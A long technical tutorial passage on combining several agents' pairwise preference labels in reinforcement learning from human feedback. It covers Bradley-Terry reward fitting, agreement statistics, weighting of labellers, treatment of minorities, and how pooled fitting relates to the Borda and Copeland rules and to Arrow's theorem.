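# Combining the preferences of several agents who label the same trajectories

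## What the label vectors contain and what has to be decided

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a system on comparisons instead of a hand-written score. A designer who cannot put "drives considerately" into a formula shows people two recordings of the system at work and asks which is better. A program then uses the answers to fit a reward function, which gives each step of behaviour a number, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains the system to collect as much reward as it can. Most work on this method treats the answers as if they all came from one person.

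Sometimes several agents compare the same two recordings. Three specialists may check a pair of simulated operations, three residents may judge a household robot they share, or three delivery companies may rate traffic recordings in which their own vehicles appear. Each comparison then yields a list of answers, which can disagree. Somebody has to turn thousands of these lists into a policy, the rule the system uses to choose its actions. That takes statistics, but also choices that more data would not settle.

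### The data format

A trajectory records the states the environment passed through in one episode and the actions every participant took in each state. Each data point consists of two trajectories, τ and τ′, and a label vector y = (y₁, …, yₙ). The entry yᵢ is +1 if labelling agent i prefers τ and −1 if it prefers τ′. A labelling agent may be a person, a group, an automated judge, or one of the participants in the episode. The data contain no scores, reasons or degrees of preference.

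Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced this formulation in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for environments in which several agents act. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) adopted it in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* to study what happens when an attacker rewrites part of the data. Two related papers use different formats. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, let each label take a middle value for indifference, which a ±1 entry cannot express. Every entry in the format above concerns the same full pair, whereas *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a network in which each agent's evaluator sees only what happened in that agent's neighbourhood, so two labels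 that differ may be about different events.

### From comparisons to rewards

*APRIL* (2012), an early method of active preference learning, had users compare whole trajectories in problems small enough for a reward built from a few hand-coded features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots. Its system ran three processes in parallel. The first produced trajectories with the current policy and used a standard algorithm to adjust that policy towards higher predicted reward. The second cut out pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and sent them to a person to compare. The third refitted the reward network to all the answers so far. The system learned most of the tasks it was tested on with between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback.

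The fitting step needs an assumption about how a preference arises from rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, originally a statistical model for paired comparisons. Let Gᵢ(τ) be agent i's return, the sum of its rewards along τ. Then

P(yᵢ = +1 | τ, τ′) = σ(Gᵢ(τ) − Gᵢ(τ′)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If the returns are equal, the agent picks either trajectory with probability one half, and as the gap grows its choice becomes nearly certain. Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), one expression covers both labels, and if the agents err independently of one another, the probability of a whole vector is the product

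P(y | τ, τ′) = σ(y₁[G₁(τ) − G₁(τ′)]) × … × σ(yₙ[Gₙ(τ) − Gₙ(τ′)]).

Fitting means finding the reward functions that make the observed vectors most probable. In practice, a program minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, which turns the product into a sum with one term for each agent. Zhang and colleagues train on this sum plus a term that smooths the predicted rewards over time.

Smoothing is needed because one label covers an entire episode. The likelihood depends only on the total reward, so a reward spread evenly over a hundred steps fits exactly as well as the same total placed on the last step, which is much harder to learn from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accepts the same drawback of working with full trajectories and notes that shorter segments would reduce it.

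Short segments, however, can leave out consequences that viewers take into account. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a car speeding towards a wall in a clip that ends just before the crash. The reward in the clip looks fine, yet most viewers would prefer a clip in which a car escapes with a scrape. They propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best available ones, and in a grid-world task regret predicted human labels better than the sum of rewards did. The two models coincide when both recordings start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. The return-based formula is therefore better justified for whole trajectories than for clips, at least where chance plays little part. Where chance plays a larger part, a person may well mark down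 a trajectory in which a foolish gamble happened to pay off.

### A small example

Suppose three agents compare three trajectories, with these returns.

| Trajectory | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The developer sees only the label vectors, not this table. If the agents answer without error, comparing A with B, A with C, and B with C gives the same vector each time, (+1, +1, −1), although agent 1's returns differ by 1 unit in the first comparison and agent 3's differ by 9 in the second. If agent 3's return from C were reduced to 4.1, the vectors would stay the same.

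Error-free labels therefore contain only an agent's ranking of the trajectories, which is not enough to compare policies when one involves chance. A policy that produces A half the time and C half the time has an expected value of 2.5 for agent 1, who would rather have B, which gives 3. If B were worth 2 to agent 1, agent 1 would prefer the policy, but every label would be the same.

Bradley-Terry noise improves the situation because the agents now contradict themselves at predictable rates. The table shows how often each agent prefers the trajectory named first.

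| Comparison | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73.1% | 1.8% |
| A over C | 95.3% | 0.01% |
| B over C | 88.1% | 0.7% |

Solving the formula for the difference in returns gives ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the observed frequency. For agent 1, 73.1% gives 1 and 95.3% gives 3, as in the table of returns. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Noisy comparisons of this kind determine the reward more precisely than noiseless ones, because the error rate shows how strong the preference is.

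That takes a lot of data. A single comparison of A with B yields the vector (+1, +1, −1) only about 52% of the time, so one vector gives little information about the sizes of the gaps. Large gaps are even harder to measure directly. Agent 3 prefers A to C only about once in 8,100 comparisons, so a dataset with a thousand of them will most likely contain no such exception. Agent 3's gap between A and C can still be estimated by way of B. Its gaps of 4 between A and B and 5 between B and C produce rare but observable exceptions, and they add up to 9.

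It also takes the right kind of noise, which is the weaker point in my view of the whole scheme's critics and defenders alike.

Skalse and colleagues stress that the sizes of preferences can be inferred from choice frequencies only if the agents err in the way the formula assumes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. If that is true of all three agents and the developer ignores it, the developer will estimate from the A-and-C frequencies that agent 1's gap is 2.3 instead of 3 and agent 3's is 2.9 instead of 9. The moderate preference shrinks by about a quarter and the strong one by two thirds, which is enough to reverse which of A and C appears to have the larger total.

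Even perfect label frequencies leave two things undetermined. The first is each agent's zero point. Adding 10 to all of agent 3's returns, making them 10, 14 and 19, changes no differences between returns and therefore no label frequencies. Christiano and colleagues had the same ambiguity with a single reward function and shifted its average to zero. With several agents, the shift can matter. For example, a rule that maximises the return of the worst-off agent picks B from the original table and A from the shifted one. Skalse and colleagues show that the ambiguity would disappear if agents could also compare fragments of behaviour with an empty trajectory, whose return is zero by definition, but comparisons between full trajectories do not fix the zero point.

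The unit of each agent's returns also has to be decided. An agent with twice the returns and twice the noise gives the same answers at the same rates, so the formula measures each agent's returns relative to that agent's own noise. Saying that agent 3 has three times as much at stake between A and C as agent 1 therefore assumes that the two label with equal noise. Zhang and colleagues simulated labels from standardised returns, which put all agents on a common scale, but real labellers may not share one.

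### Three situations behind the same labels

Suppose a developer repeatedly receives (+1, +1, −1) for A over B. What to do with these labels depends on who the agents are and what the developer asked them.

If the labelers are the three specialists, and they were asked in which operation the patient lost less blood, there is one right answer and at least one of them is wrong. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the standard method always assumes a single true reward, which everyone's answers reflect with some noise. On that assumption, the example would be wrong to list separate returns for each specialist, since all three would be judging the same returns with varying skill. The developer has to decide whether the disagreement looks like error, and then how to merge the labels and how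 much weight to give each specialist.

The three residents may all be right, since Agent 3 does better under B and the others do better under A, but the robot can have only one policy. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what goes wrong if the developer pools such labels. Half of a population values three options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Every pairwise comparison then splits fifty-fifty, so a reward model fitted to the pooled labels, with no record of who gave each one, cannot distinguish the compromise from the extremes. Keeping the two groups' labels separate makes it possible to identify the compromise. The developer must therefore choose between taking a vote among the residents, with some provision for majority preferences that form a cycle, and learning a separate reward model for each resident. Separate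 models also require a welfare function, a rule that combines several agents' values into one number to maximise.

Unlike the residents, the delivery companies also drive. They are players, meaning that each labels trajectories that its own actions helped to produce and can change its behaviour afterwards. A complete table of returns for A, B and C would not be enough, because it leaves out what company 3 would get by driving differently while the other two carried on as before. If company 3 would gain, the expected trajectory will not happen. The usual target is therefore an equilibrium, a joint policy from which no player gains by deviating alone, and the developer needs comparisons that cover the deviations as well as the equilibrium.

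The ±1 entries look alike in all three cases, so telling the cases apart requires information from outside the data. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes them by the role the designers give their annotators. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement, in which case the designers are free to overrule them. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold some authority over the outcome as representatives of the people affected. The wording of the question often indicates the role. Asking which output best fits company policy, for example, gives annotators a different role from asking whether a system should be allowed to produce an output at all. The role also changes what counts as good data. High agreement between annotators is reassuring if they are reporting a fact, but among representatives of a divided population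 it may only mean that the developer recruited too narrow a group.

Real projects can have features of more than one of these cases. Mu and colleagues assign each acting agent a teacher, which may be just an automated rule, so their setup resembles the delivery companies. But they also assume a true global reward for the task, and each teacher judges how well its agent serves the common goal, so the setup also resembles the specialists. Coyne recommends splitting a labelling task into separate dimensions and treating each according to its role. For example, a driving system might take the traffic rules from experts and the trade-off between speed and comfort from its passengers.

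Whichever case applies, the developer has to decide how much false data the method should withstand, because an agent that knows how the developer will use its labels may have reason to misreport them, and an outsider may tamper with the file. After training, somebody has to check the resulting policy against each agent's preferences separately, since the average can be good even when one agent is in the position of agent 3 under A.

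## Telling labelling errors from real disagreement

The specialists' disagreement calls for correction and the residents' for a compromise, so a developer who confuses the two will either preserve mistakes or override somebody's interests. The labels offer some evidence about which case applies, but only if several agents label the same pairs and the file records who gave each label. Public datasets rarely combine annotator identifiers with several labels per item, as Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) note in *Crowd-PrefRL*. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits rewards to the share of annotators who preferred each option, and for one of its four datasets that meant discarding every pair with only one label.

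### Agreement between agents and within one agent

The simplest statistic is A, the share of comparisons on which two agents give the same label. Since two agents who toss coins also agree half the time, analysts usually correct for chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where C is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa computes C from each agent's own label frequencies, and Krippendorff's alpha computes it from the pooled frequencies.

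Both scores depend heavily on how common each label is. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which 95% of items belong to one category. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a score of −0.05. With trajectory pairs, this is easy to fix by showing each pair in random order. Both labels are then equally common, so C is one half and κ = 2A − 1.

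The table applies this to the three agents of the running example, with Bradley-Terry noise and equal numbers of all three comparisons.

| Labels compared | Identical | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 and agent 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Agent 1 and agent 3 | 15% | −0.70 |
| Agent 1, same pairs twice | 77% | 0.54 |
| Agent 3, same pairs twice | 98% | 0.97 |

If two agents are trying to give the same answer and each is right at least half the time, independent mistakes can't pull their agreement below 50%. An agreement of 15% therefore needs another explanation, either that agent 3 has misread the question or that it has different preferences.

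Most real disagreement is less complete, and then repeated labels help. Suppose two agents prefer the first trajectory of some pair with probabilities p and q. The chance that their labels match is (p − q)² lower than the average chance that two labels from the same agent match. If this gap is zero, noise alone explains the disagreement on that pair. A positive gap doesn't always indicate a conflict, which requires p and q to lie on opposite sides of one half. For example, a careful specialist with p = 0.9 and a careless one with q = 0.6 produce a gap of 0.09, although both lean the same way. The repeats also have to be fresh judgements, so the developer should leave time between them and swap the order of the two trajectories.

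Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this check should come before combining labels, because people often answer without holding an opinion or make one up on the spot. In two datasets, they found that inconsistency systematically leaned in particular directions, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not average it out. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

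However, this kind of filtering can remove the wrong agents. Agent 1 repeats its labels less reliably than agent 3 only because its returns from the three trajectories are closer together. A developer who dropped the least consistent agents would drop agents 1 and 2 and keep agent 3.

Published agreement rates for human preference labels are well below 100%. *The Human Factor* (Páez Franco, 2024) cites rates from early chatbot projects of 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's training labellers. *TaP* (2025), which presents a framework for generating preference data automatically, reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025) reports scores between 0.41 and 0.45 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two annotators, though the lower scores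 are based on 30 shared samples per test set. The tasks differ too much for these numbers to show a trend.

It is hard to infer how often people make labelling errors from an agreement rate alone. A rate of 72.6% would arise if each person had about an 84% chance of answering a factual question correctly. It would also arise if nobody made mistakes but about 16% of people wanted the opposite of the rest. Asking each person the same question twice would separate the two cases. People in the second case would always repeat their answers, while people in the first would do so only 72.6% of the time, assuming their errors were independent.

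High agreement also needs caution, because it doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. In *TaP*, language model annotators agreed with one another on over 90% of samples, more than the human annotators did, but models trained on similar text may share mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a binary question have perfect chance-corrected agreement.

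### A hidden right answer

Dawid and Skene introduced the standard model for the specialists' case in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They wanted to estimate the error rates of people compiling patient records when nobody knew the true entries. In the two-label version, every comparison has an unobserved right answer z, either +1 or −1. Each agent reports z with a fixed error rate, which may depend on z. Given z, the agents' errors are independent.

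The estimation alternates between guessing the answers and grading the agents:

1. Take the majority label on each comparison as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each agent's error rates by checking its labels against the provisional answers.
3. Use those error rates to compute, for each comparison, the probability that the right answer is +1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with these probabilities as the provisional answers, until the numbers settle.

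Each round raises the probability of the observed labels under the model or leaves it unchanged. The procedure can still settle on a poor solution if the majority vote was a bad starting point.

Estimating error rates from the labels alone also requires enough agents. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count 2R + 1 unknowns for R observers: two error rates per observer, plus the share of positive cases. The observers' label patterns give 2ᴿ − 1 independent frequencies. With three observers, both counts are seven, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns but not to test the assumptions. With four observers, there are fifteen frequencies for nine unknowns, and the extra frequencies allow a test of fit.

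Walter and Irwig's example shows why that surplus matters. Three radiologists each read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung lining, and they disagreed on 145 of them. The model estimates that the second reader missed 36% of true cases, against 24% and 25% for the others, and raised about three times as many false alarms. Walter and Irwig suggest that the second reader was less accurate or used different diagnostic criteria. They add that the first and third readers may instead have tended to make the same mistakes, which would also fit the data. The counts from three readers are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

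### Giving better agents more weight

Suppose for now that the assumptions hold, and that three specialists have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 whichever trajectory is better. A majority vote is right when at least two of them are:

(0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6) + 2 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.792.

The vote is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than asking the best specialist alone.

Probability theory gives a better rule. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a +1 from an agent with accuracy a multiplies the odds that +1 is right by a / (1 − a), and a −1 divides them by the same factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted vote in which each agent's weight is ln(a / (1 − a)). The weights here are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker specialists have a combined weight of 0.81, so they cannot outvote the strong one, and accuracy rises to 90%. Six weaker specialists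 who agreed could outvote the strong one.

The developer does not know these accuracies but can recover them from the agreement scores. If errors are independent and the order of each pair is random, then

κᵢⱼ = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1).

The strong specialist has κ = 0.16 with each of the other two agents, who have κ = 0.04 with each other. Multiplying the two scores that involve the strong specialist and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so the strong specialist's accuracy a₁ is either 0.9 or 0.1. Replacing every accuracy a with 1 − a leaves all agreement scores unchanged, so choosing 0.9 requires assuming that most agents do better than chance. Estimating a score of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 comparisons.

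Parisi, Strino and colleagues generalised this calculation to any number of agents in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013). They put the covariances between all pairs of agents in a matrix. Under the independence assumption, each off-diagonal entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, so these entries match those of a rank-one matrix. The leading eigenvector of that rank-one matrix lists the agents' values of 2a − 1, up to a common scale. They use its entries as voting weights, which approximates the log-odds rule when accuracies are near one half. This method avoids the alternating steps, and its result is also a better starting point for them than a majority vote.

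### Crowd-PrefRL

Chhan and colleagues applied the spectral method to trajectory comparisons. Their system uses Christiano and colleagues' basic training loop, but has the whole crowd compare each pair of clips and merges the answers into one label using the eigenvector weights.

They tested it on simulated users who all judged by the same true reward but differed in randomness, short-sightedness and accidental slips. Most users had error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found in people. For a simulated walking robot, they drew 100 random crowds of 7 users, 100 of 11 and 100 of 15. The weighted labels had a lower error rate than majority labels in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. The advantage was larger when the users' error rates varied more. The weighted labels also had a lower error rate than the best single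 user in nearly all crowds.

A difference of a few points in label error affected the trained policies. With a 15-user crowd where weighting reduced label error by about four points, weighted labels led to higher returns than majority labels on all three locomotion tasks, and on two of them the policy came close to one trained on perfect labels. With a second crowd, where the two rules made similar numbers of errors, the benefit was small. This part of the evidence is thinner because it comes from only two crowds, and the results are averages of six runs, after Chhan and colleagues discarded the best two and worst two of ten.

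In a separate experiment, Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 users with a real disagreement. Eleven wanted a one-legged robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. They trained a policy on the average of the two rewards and had the crowd compare 100 pairs of its trajectories. Early in training, after 25,000 steps, the users' weights fell into two groups, with the minority below about zero and the majority above. In a crowd of 150, split 110 to 40, a standard clustering method found two groups from the weights without the number of groups being set in advance. Merging each group's labels separately then reproduced that group's true preferences with about 1% error for the minority and none for the majority.

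After 100,000 steps the groups were no longer visible in the weights, although each user still judged by the same reward. The robot had learned to go both further and higher, so trajectories that went further also went higher and the two groups no longer disagreed about them. Failing to find groups therefore shows only that the agents agree about the trajectories they have seen. They can disagree again when the policy starts to produce different ones.

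### How the weighting treats a minority

The weights that identified the minority are also used to merge the labels, and a negative weight counts an agent's vote for the other side. This is reasonable for a specialist who reads the scale backwards because, as Passonneau and Carpenter observe, an annotator who is always wrong about a binary question provides as much information as one who is always right.

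The calculation gives a badly wrong result on the running example. Agents 1 and 2 have κ = 0.54 with each other, and each has κ = −0.70 with agent 3. If we assume that most agents are better than chance, the equations give accuracies of 0.87 for agents 1 and 2 and 0.02 for agent 3. The log-odds weights are then 1.87, 1.87 and −3.78. Because 3.78 is slightly more than twice 1.87, the merged label is always the opposite of agent 3's label.

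The model fits these labels perfectly, as it can with three agents, and nothing in the output looks wrong. Yet the resulting policy would aim for A, where agent 3 gets nothing, and avoid C, where the three agents' total return is highest. The developer could set negative weights to zero, but that would still ignore agent 3's preferences, even though it would no longer count them negatively.

A minority whose wishes are merely unrelated to the majority's fares little better. Parisi and colleagues designed their method partly to resist a "cartel", a group of voters who push towards their own target. They prove that the cartel members' weights go to zero as the data grow if their target is unrelated to the truth and they have less combined influence on the covariances than the honest voters. The proof does not depend on the cartel's motives, and Chhan and colleagues call any minority with a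 consistently different goal a cartel. The protection against saboteurs therefore also removes the influence of residents with unusual needs.

Other methods build the assumption of labelling error into the reward model. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, limit how much the labels can change the reward model's internal representation, and average several such models, giving more weight to the confident ones. They simulated 100 imperfect annotators and sent each query to one of them at random. On the walking task, these labels roughly halved the score of an existing algorithm, and the new method recovered almost all of the loss. But every simulated annotator judged by the same true reward, so the result is evidence of robustness to mistakes, not to real disagreement. The simulation also treats short-sightedness as a defect, though some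 people may prefer results sooner.

Páez Franco simulated "conflicting" feedback by reversing preferences at random. Reversing 25% of them significantly reduced the trained agent's reward on two of three control tasks. On the simplest task, the loss at that level was not significant when the system chose its queries actively. In a real conflict, however, the labels depend on which resident gave them, so sorting them by resident recovers the opposed preferences. Random reversal lacks this pattern, and no sorting helps when it affects half of all labels.

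### Looking for blocs, and what they mean

With four or more agents, the developer can check whether one hidden answer explains all the agreement scores. If it does, then

κ₁₂κ₃₄ = κ₁₃κ₂₄ = κ₁₄κ₂₃,

apart from sampling error, because each product contains the same four accuracies.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 judge a car by its speed and agents 3 and 4 by its comfort, each following their own criterion 90% of the time. The score between the two agents in each pair is then 0.64. If speed and comfort are unrelated in the trajectories shown, the score between agents from different pairs is zero. The three products are therefore 0.41, 0 and 0, so the single-answer model fails. For larger crowds, Parisi and colleagues show that one such bloc gives the covariance matrix a second independent component, and they conjecture that each further bloc adds another.

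The check misses real disagreement when the conflict is sharpest. If the faster trajectory is always the less comfortable one, the scores across the pairs become −0.64 and all three products equal 0.41. The labels then fit a single correct answer that two of the agents nearly always get wrong. The developer should therefore look for strongly negative scores as well as for failures of fit.

A bloc can also appear among labellers with no conflicting interests. Parisi and colleagues applied their method to 33 machine-learning algorithms, which have no interests, on 17 real datasets. On several datasets the algorithms' covariance matrix was far from rank one, with a second component averaging 15% of the total, and on others many algorithms made identical errors. People who attended the same training session, or automated judges built on the same language model, could form a bloc in the same way.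 If the same bloc appears in two halves of the data, it is not a sampling fluke, but it could still come from a shared mistake.

To go further, the developer needs information that the labels do not contain. Someone can measure the blood loss in a sample of the operations and grade the three specialists against the measurements. This also shows which of two opposed blocs is right, which cannot be determined from the agreement scores. No measurement could show that a resident is wrong to want a quieter robot, but the developer can ask residents for their reasons, or show them consequences that the recordings left out, to check whether they understood what they were comparing. If a resident changes sides on learning that the quieter robot also leaves the stove on, the original label was probably a mistake. A resident who keeps the same answer after seeing everything the others saw more likely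 has a different preference, but may just be stubborn.

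## Merging the labels into one vote or one reward model

Even when the three residents really do want different things, their robot needs a single policy. The cheapest way to get one is to merge the labels, so that the training algorithm sees only one set of preferences. A developer can do this in two ways:

1. Vote first. On each comparison, count the entries of the label vector and keep the trajectory that more than half of the agents prefer. Then fit one reward function to these winners.
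2. Pool everything. Treat each entry as a separate comparison, so that 1,000 vectors from three agents become 3,000 single labels. Then fit one Bradley-Terry reward to all of them.

Both procedures discard the record of who gave which label, and both favour the larger side, so one might expect them to agree. In the running example they don't. If the three agents compare A with B 1,000 times, their answers will on average divide like this:

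| Labels for A | Labels for B | Number of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 532 |
| 1 | 2 | 387 |
| 0 | 3 | 71 |

A wins 542 of the 1,000 votes, but B gets 1,519 of the 3,000 labels, because a vote on each vector ignores the margin and B wins by larger margins. Agent 3 almost always chooses B, so nearly all of A's wins are two to one, while B wins unanimously whenever agents 1 and 2 both happen to choose it.

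| Comparison | Share of pooled labels | Share of vectors won |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 49.3% | 54.2% |
| A over C | 63.5% | 90.7% |
| B over C | 58.9% | 77.7% |

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in pairwise majority votes. B is the Condorcet winner in the pooled labels, while A is the Condorcet winner in the vector votes. The difference depends on the number of agents. With 3,000 agents who had the same preferences in the same proportions, most of the chance variation would average out within each vector, and B would win about 84% of the votes against A.

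With only three agents, either result takes a lot of data to detect. B's share of 50.7% is two standard errors above one half only after more than 4,000 comparisons of that pair, and A's share of 54.2% only after nearly 600.

### Why the pooled fit counts wins

B is the Condorcet winner of the pooled labels, but the pooled fit ranks A first, with rewards of about 0.17 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.30 for C.

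To see why, let p(a, c) be the share of pooled labels that prefer a to c, and suppose the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair. The fit minimises the negative log-likelihood. Its derivative with respect to the reward r(a) is proportional to

Σ [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)], summed over every c other than a.

At the minimum this is zero, so the model's predicted total of wins for a equals the observed total. Adding ½ to both totals, as if a had also been compared with itself, makes the predicted total f(r(a)), where f(x) = Σ σ(x − r(c)), summed over all trajectories c. The function f is the same for every trajectory and strictly increasing, so trajectories with more observed wins get higher rewards.

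A's total is 0.493 + 0.635 = 1.128, compared with 1.096 for B and 0.775 for C. A loses narrowly to B but beats C by more than B does, which gives A the highest total. The single reward scale cannot reproduce all three observed shares. It predicts 51.1% for A over B, 61.7% for A over C and 60.7% for B over C, each off by about 1.8 percentage points.

Ranking options by total wins is an old voting rule called the Borda count. In its usual form, each voter ranks m options and gives m − 1 points to the first, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero, so an option gets one point for each option it beats on that voter's ballot. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry fitting produces the Borda ranking, assuming unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give each option any value.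 A penalty on large rewards does not change the ranking.

### The information that pooling hides

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity. A label vector records who gave each label, so here the developer creates the hidden context by pooling the labels.

One of their examples is a chatbot that advises school students on university applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. The grant information is a small nuisance to the majority and very valuable to the minority, but each user's preference counts as one win, so the pooled reward favours leaving it out. The pooled fit likewise puts C last, even though its total return over the three agents is 11, against 10 for B and 8 for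 A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if the individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. Agent 3's departure on C is far larger than on B, so the example does not meet this condition.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous, error-free comparisons. For example, lowering agent 3's return from C to 4.1, as in the first section, changes no error-free label, but it reduces C's total from 11 to 6.1, which leaves B with the highest total. They acknowledge that underweighting extreme values can be an advantage, because a few agents with extreme preferences could dominate a rule that followed the average.

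They tested the effect of pooling on a public dataset of chatbot comparisons in which half the labels were for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They then used the reward models to score pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on both halves gave the harmful answer the higher reward for 25% of prompts. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 4%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

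To fix this, they fit a distribution of values for each answer instead of a single number. The distribution is wide where the two kinds of label conflict. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of the distribution reduced the jailbreak rate to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary pooled model. This method is useful when nobody recorded who gave each label. A developer who has label vectors can look up the disagreement directly.

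### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Suppose the developer pools the labels from every comparison of a pair and replaces them with one majority label. Every p(a, c) is then 1 or 0. The derivation above still applies, but a trajectory's total wins are now the number of opponents it defeats by majority. Ranking trajectories by that number is the Copeland rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) establish this result in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* and call the method Copeland RLHF.

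If the majority labels fit a ranking perfectly, the likelihood keeps increasing as the rewards move further apart, so no finite rewards maximize it. A small penalty on large rewards fixes this and preserves the ranking.

A developer who takes a vote on each vector and keeps every winner gets an intermediate result. If each pair has only one vector, the result is again the Copeland ranking. If comparisons are repeated and noisy, the winners still vary, and the fit computes a Borda count of the vector votes. The table gives the scores each procedure uses to rank the three trajectories.

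| Procedure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all labels | 1.128 | 1.096 | 0.775 |
| Keep the winner of each vector | 1.449 | 1.236 | 0.315 |
| One majority label per pair, from all labels | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One majority label per pair, from the vector winners | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The third procedure chooses B, and the other three choose A. Pooling favours A because of its better record against C, and the votes on vectors favour A because they ignore margins. If the agents labelled without error, all four procedures would choose A, since agents 1 and 2 both rank it first.

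The Borda and Copeland rules can choose different winners even when the votes contain no noise. Suppose three of five voters rank the options A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both rivals three to two, so the Copeland rule chooses A. The Borda count chooses B, with 7 points to A's 6, because B is never ranked last.

### Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, compares such rules by whether they meet requirements called axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on two. Pareto optimality requires the group ranking to put a above b if every voter prefers a to b. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return the majority ranking if the majority preferences on all pairs fit together into one. If we read label shares as votes in the running example, the majority ranking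 is B, A, C. The pooled fit returns a different ranking, so it violates pairwise majority consistency.

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that some reasonable-looking axioms cannot all hold. His theorem concerns a rule that takes one complete ranking from each of finitely many voters, possibly with ties, and returns a group ranking. There must be at least three options, and the rule must satisfy these conditions:

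- It returns a complete and transitive ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It satisfies Pareto optimality.
- The group's order of a and b depends only on how each voter orders a and b. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that every such rule is a dictatorship: there is one voter whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Error-free labels contain only rankings, so the theorem applies to any method that merges them into a ranking and has to work for all possible preferences. The Borda count and the Copeland rule both violate independence. The running example shows a similar effect with noisy labels. If the developer deletes all comparisons involving C, the labels for A and B stay the same, but the pooled fit now ranks B above A.

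Whether this is a fault is debatable. C's results contain some information about how strongly the agents feel, and the Borda count uses it. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, explains that the Borda count satisfies a weaker version of independence, which also takes into account how many options each voter places between a and b.

Some sets of preferences avoid the problem in Arrow's theorem. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on a line so that each voter likes options less the further they lie from that voter's favourite, in either direction. With an odd number of voters, simple majority voting then gives a ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions. The agents in the running example have single-peaked preferences, with B in the middle. Problems such as majority cycles require more varied rankings.

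Arrow's theorem also doesn't cover methods that use the strength of preferences, which noisy labels partly reveal. But Amartya Sen later showed that even when strength is measured for each agent, the impossibility remains unless the measurements can be compared between agents. The developer therefore still faces the problem of units described in the first section. The theorem also has little bearing on the three specialists. They are trying to report one correct answer, so the developer should judge a merging rule by how often it produces that answer.

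### When the reward has to generalise

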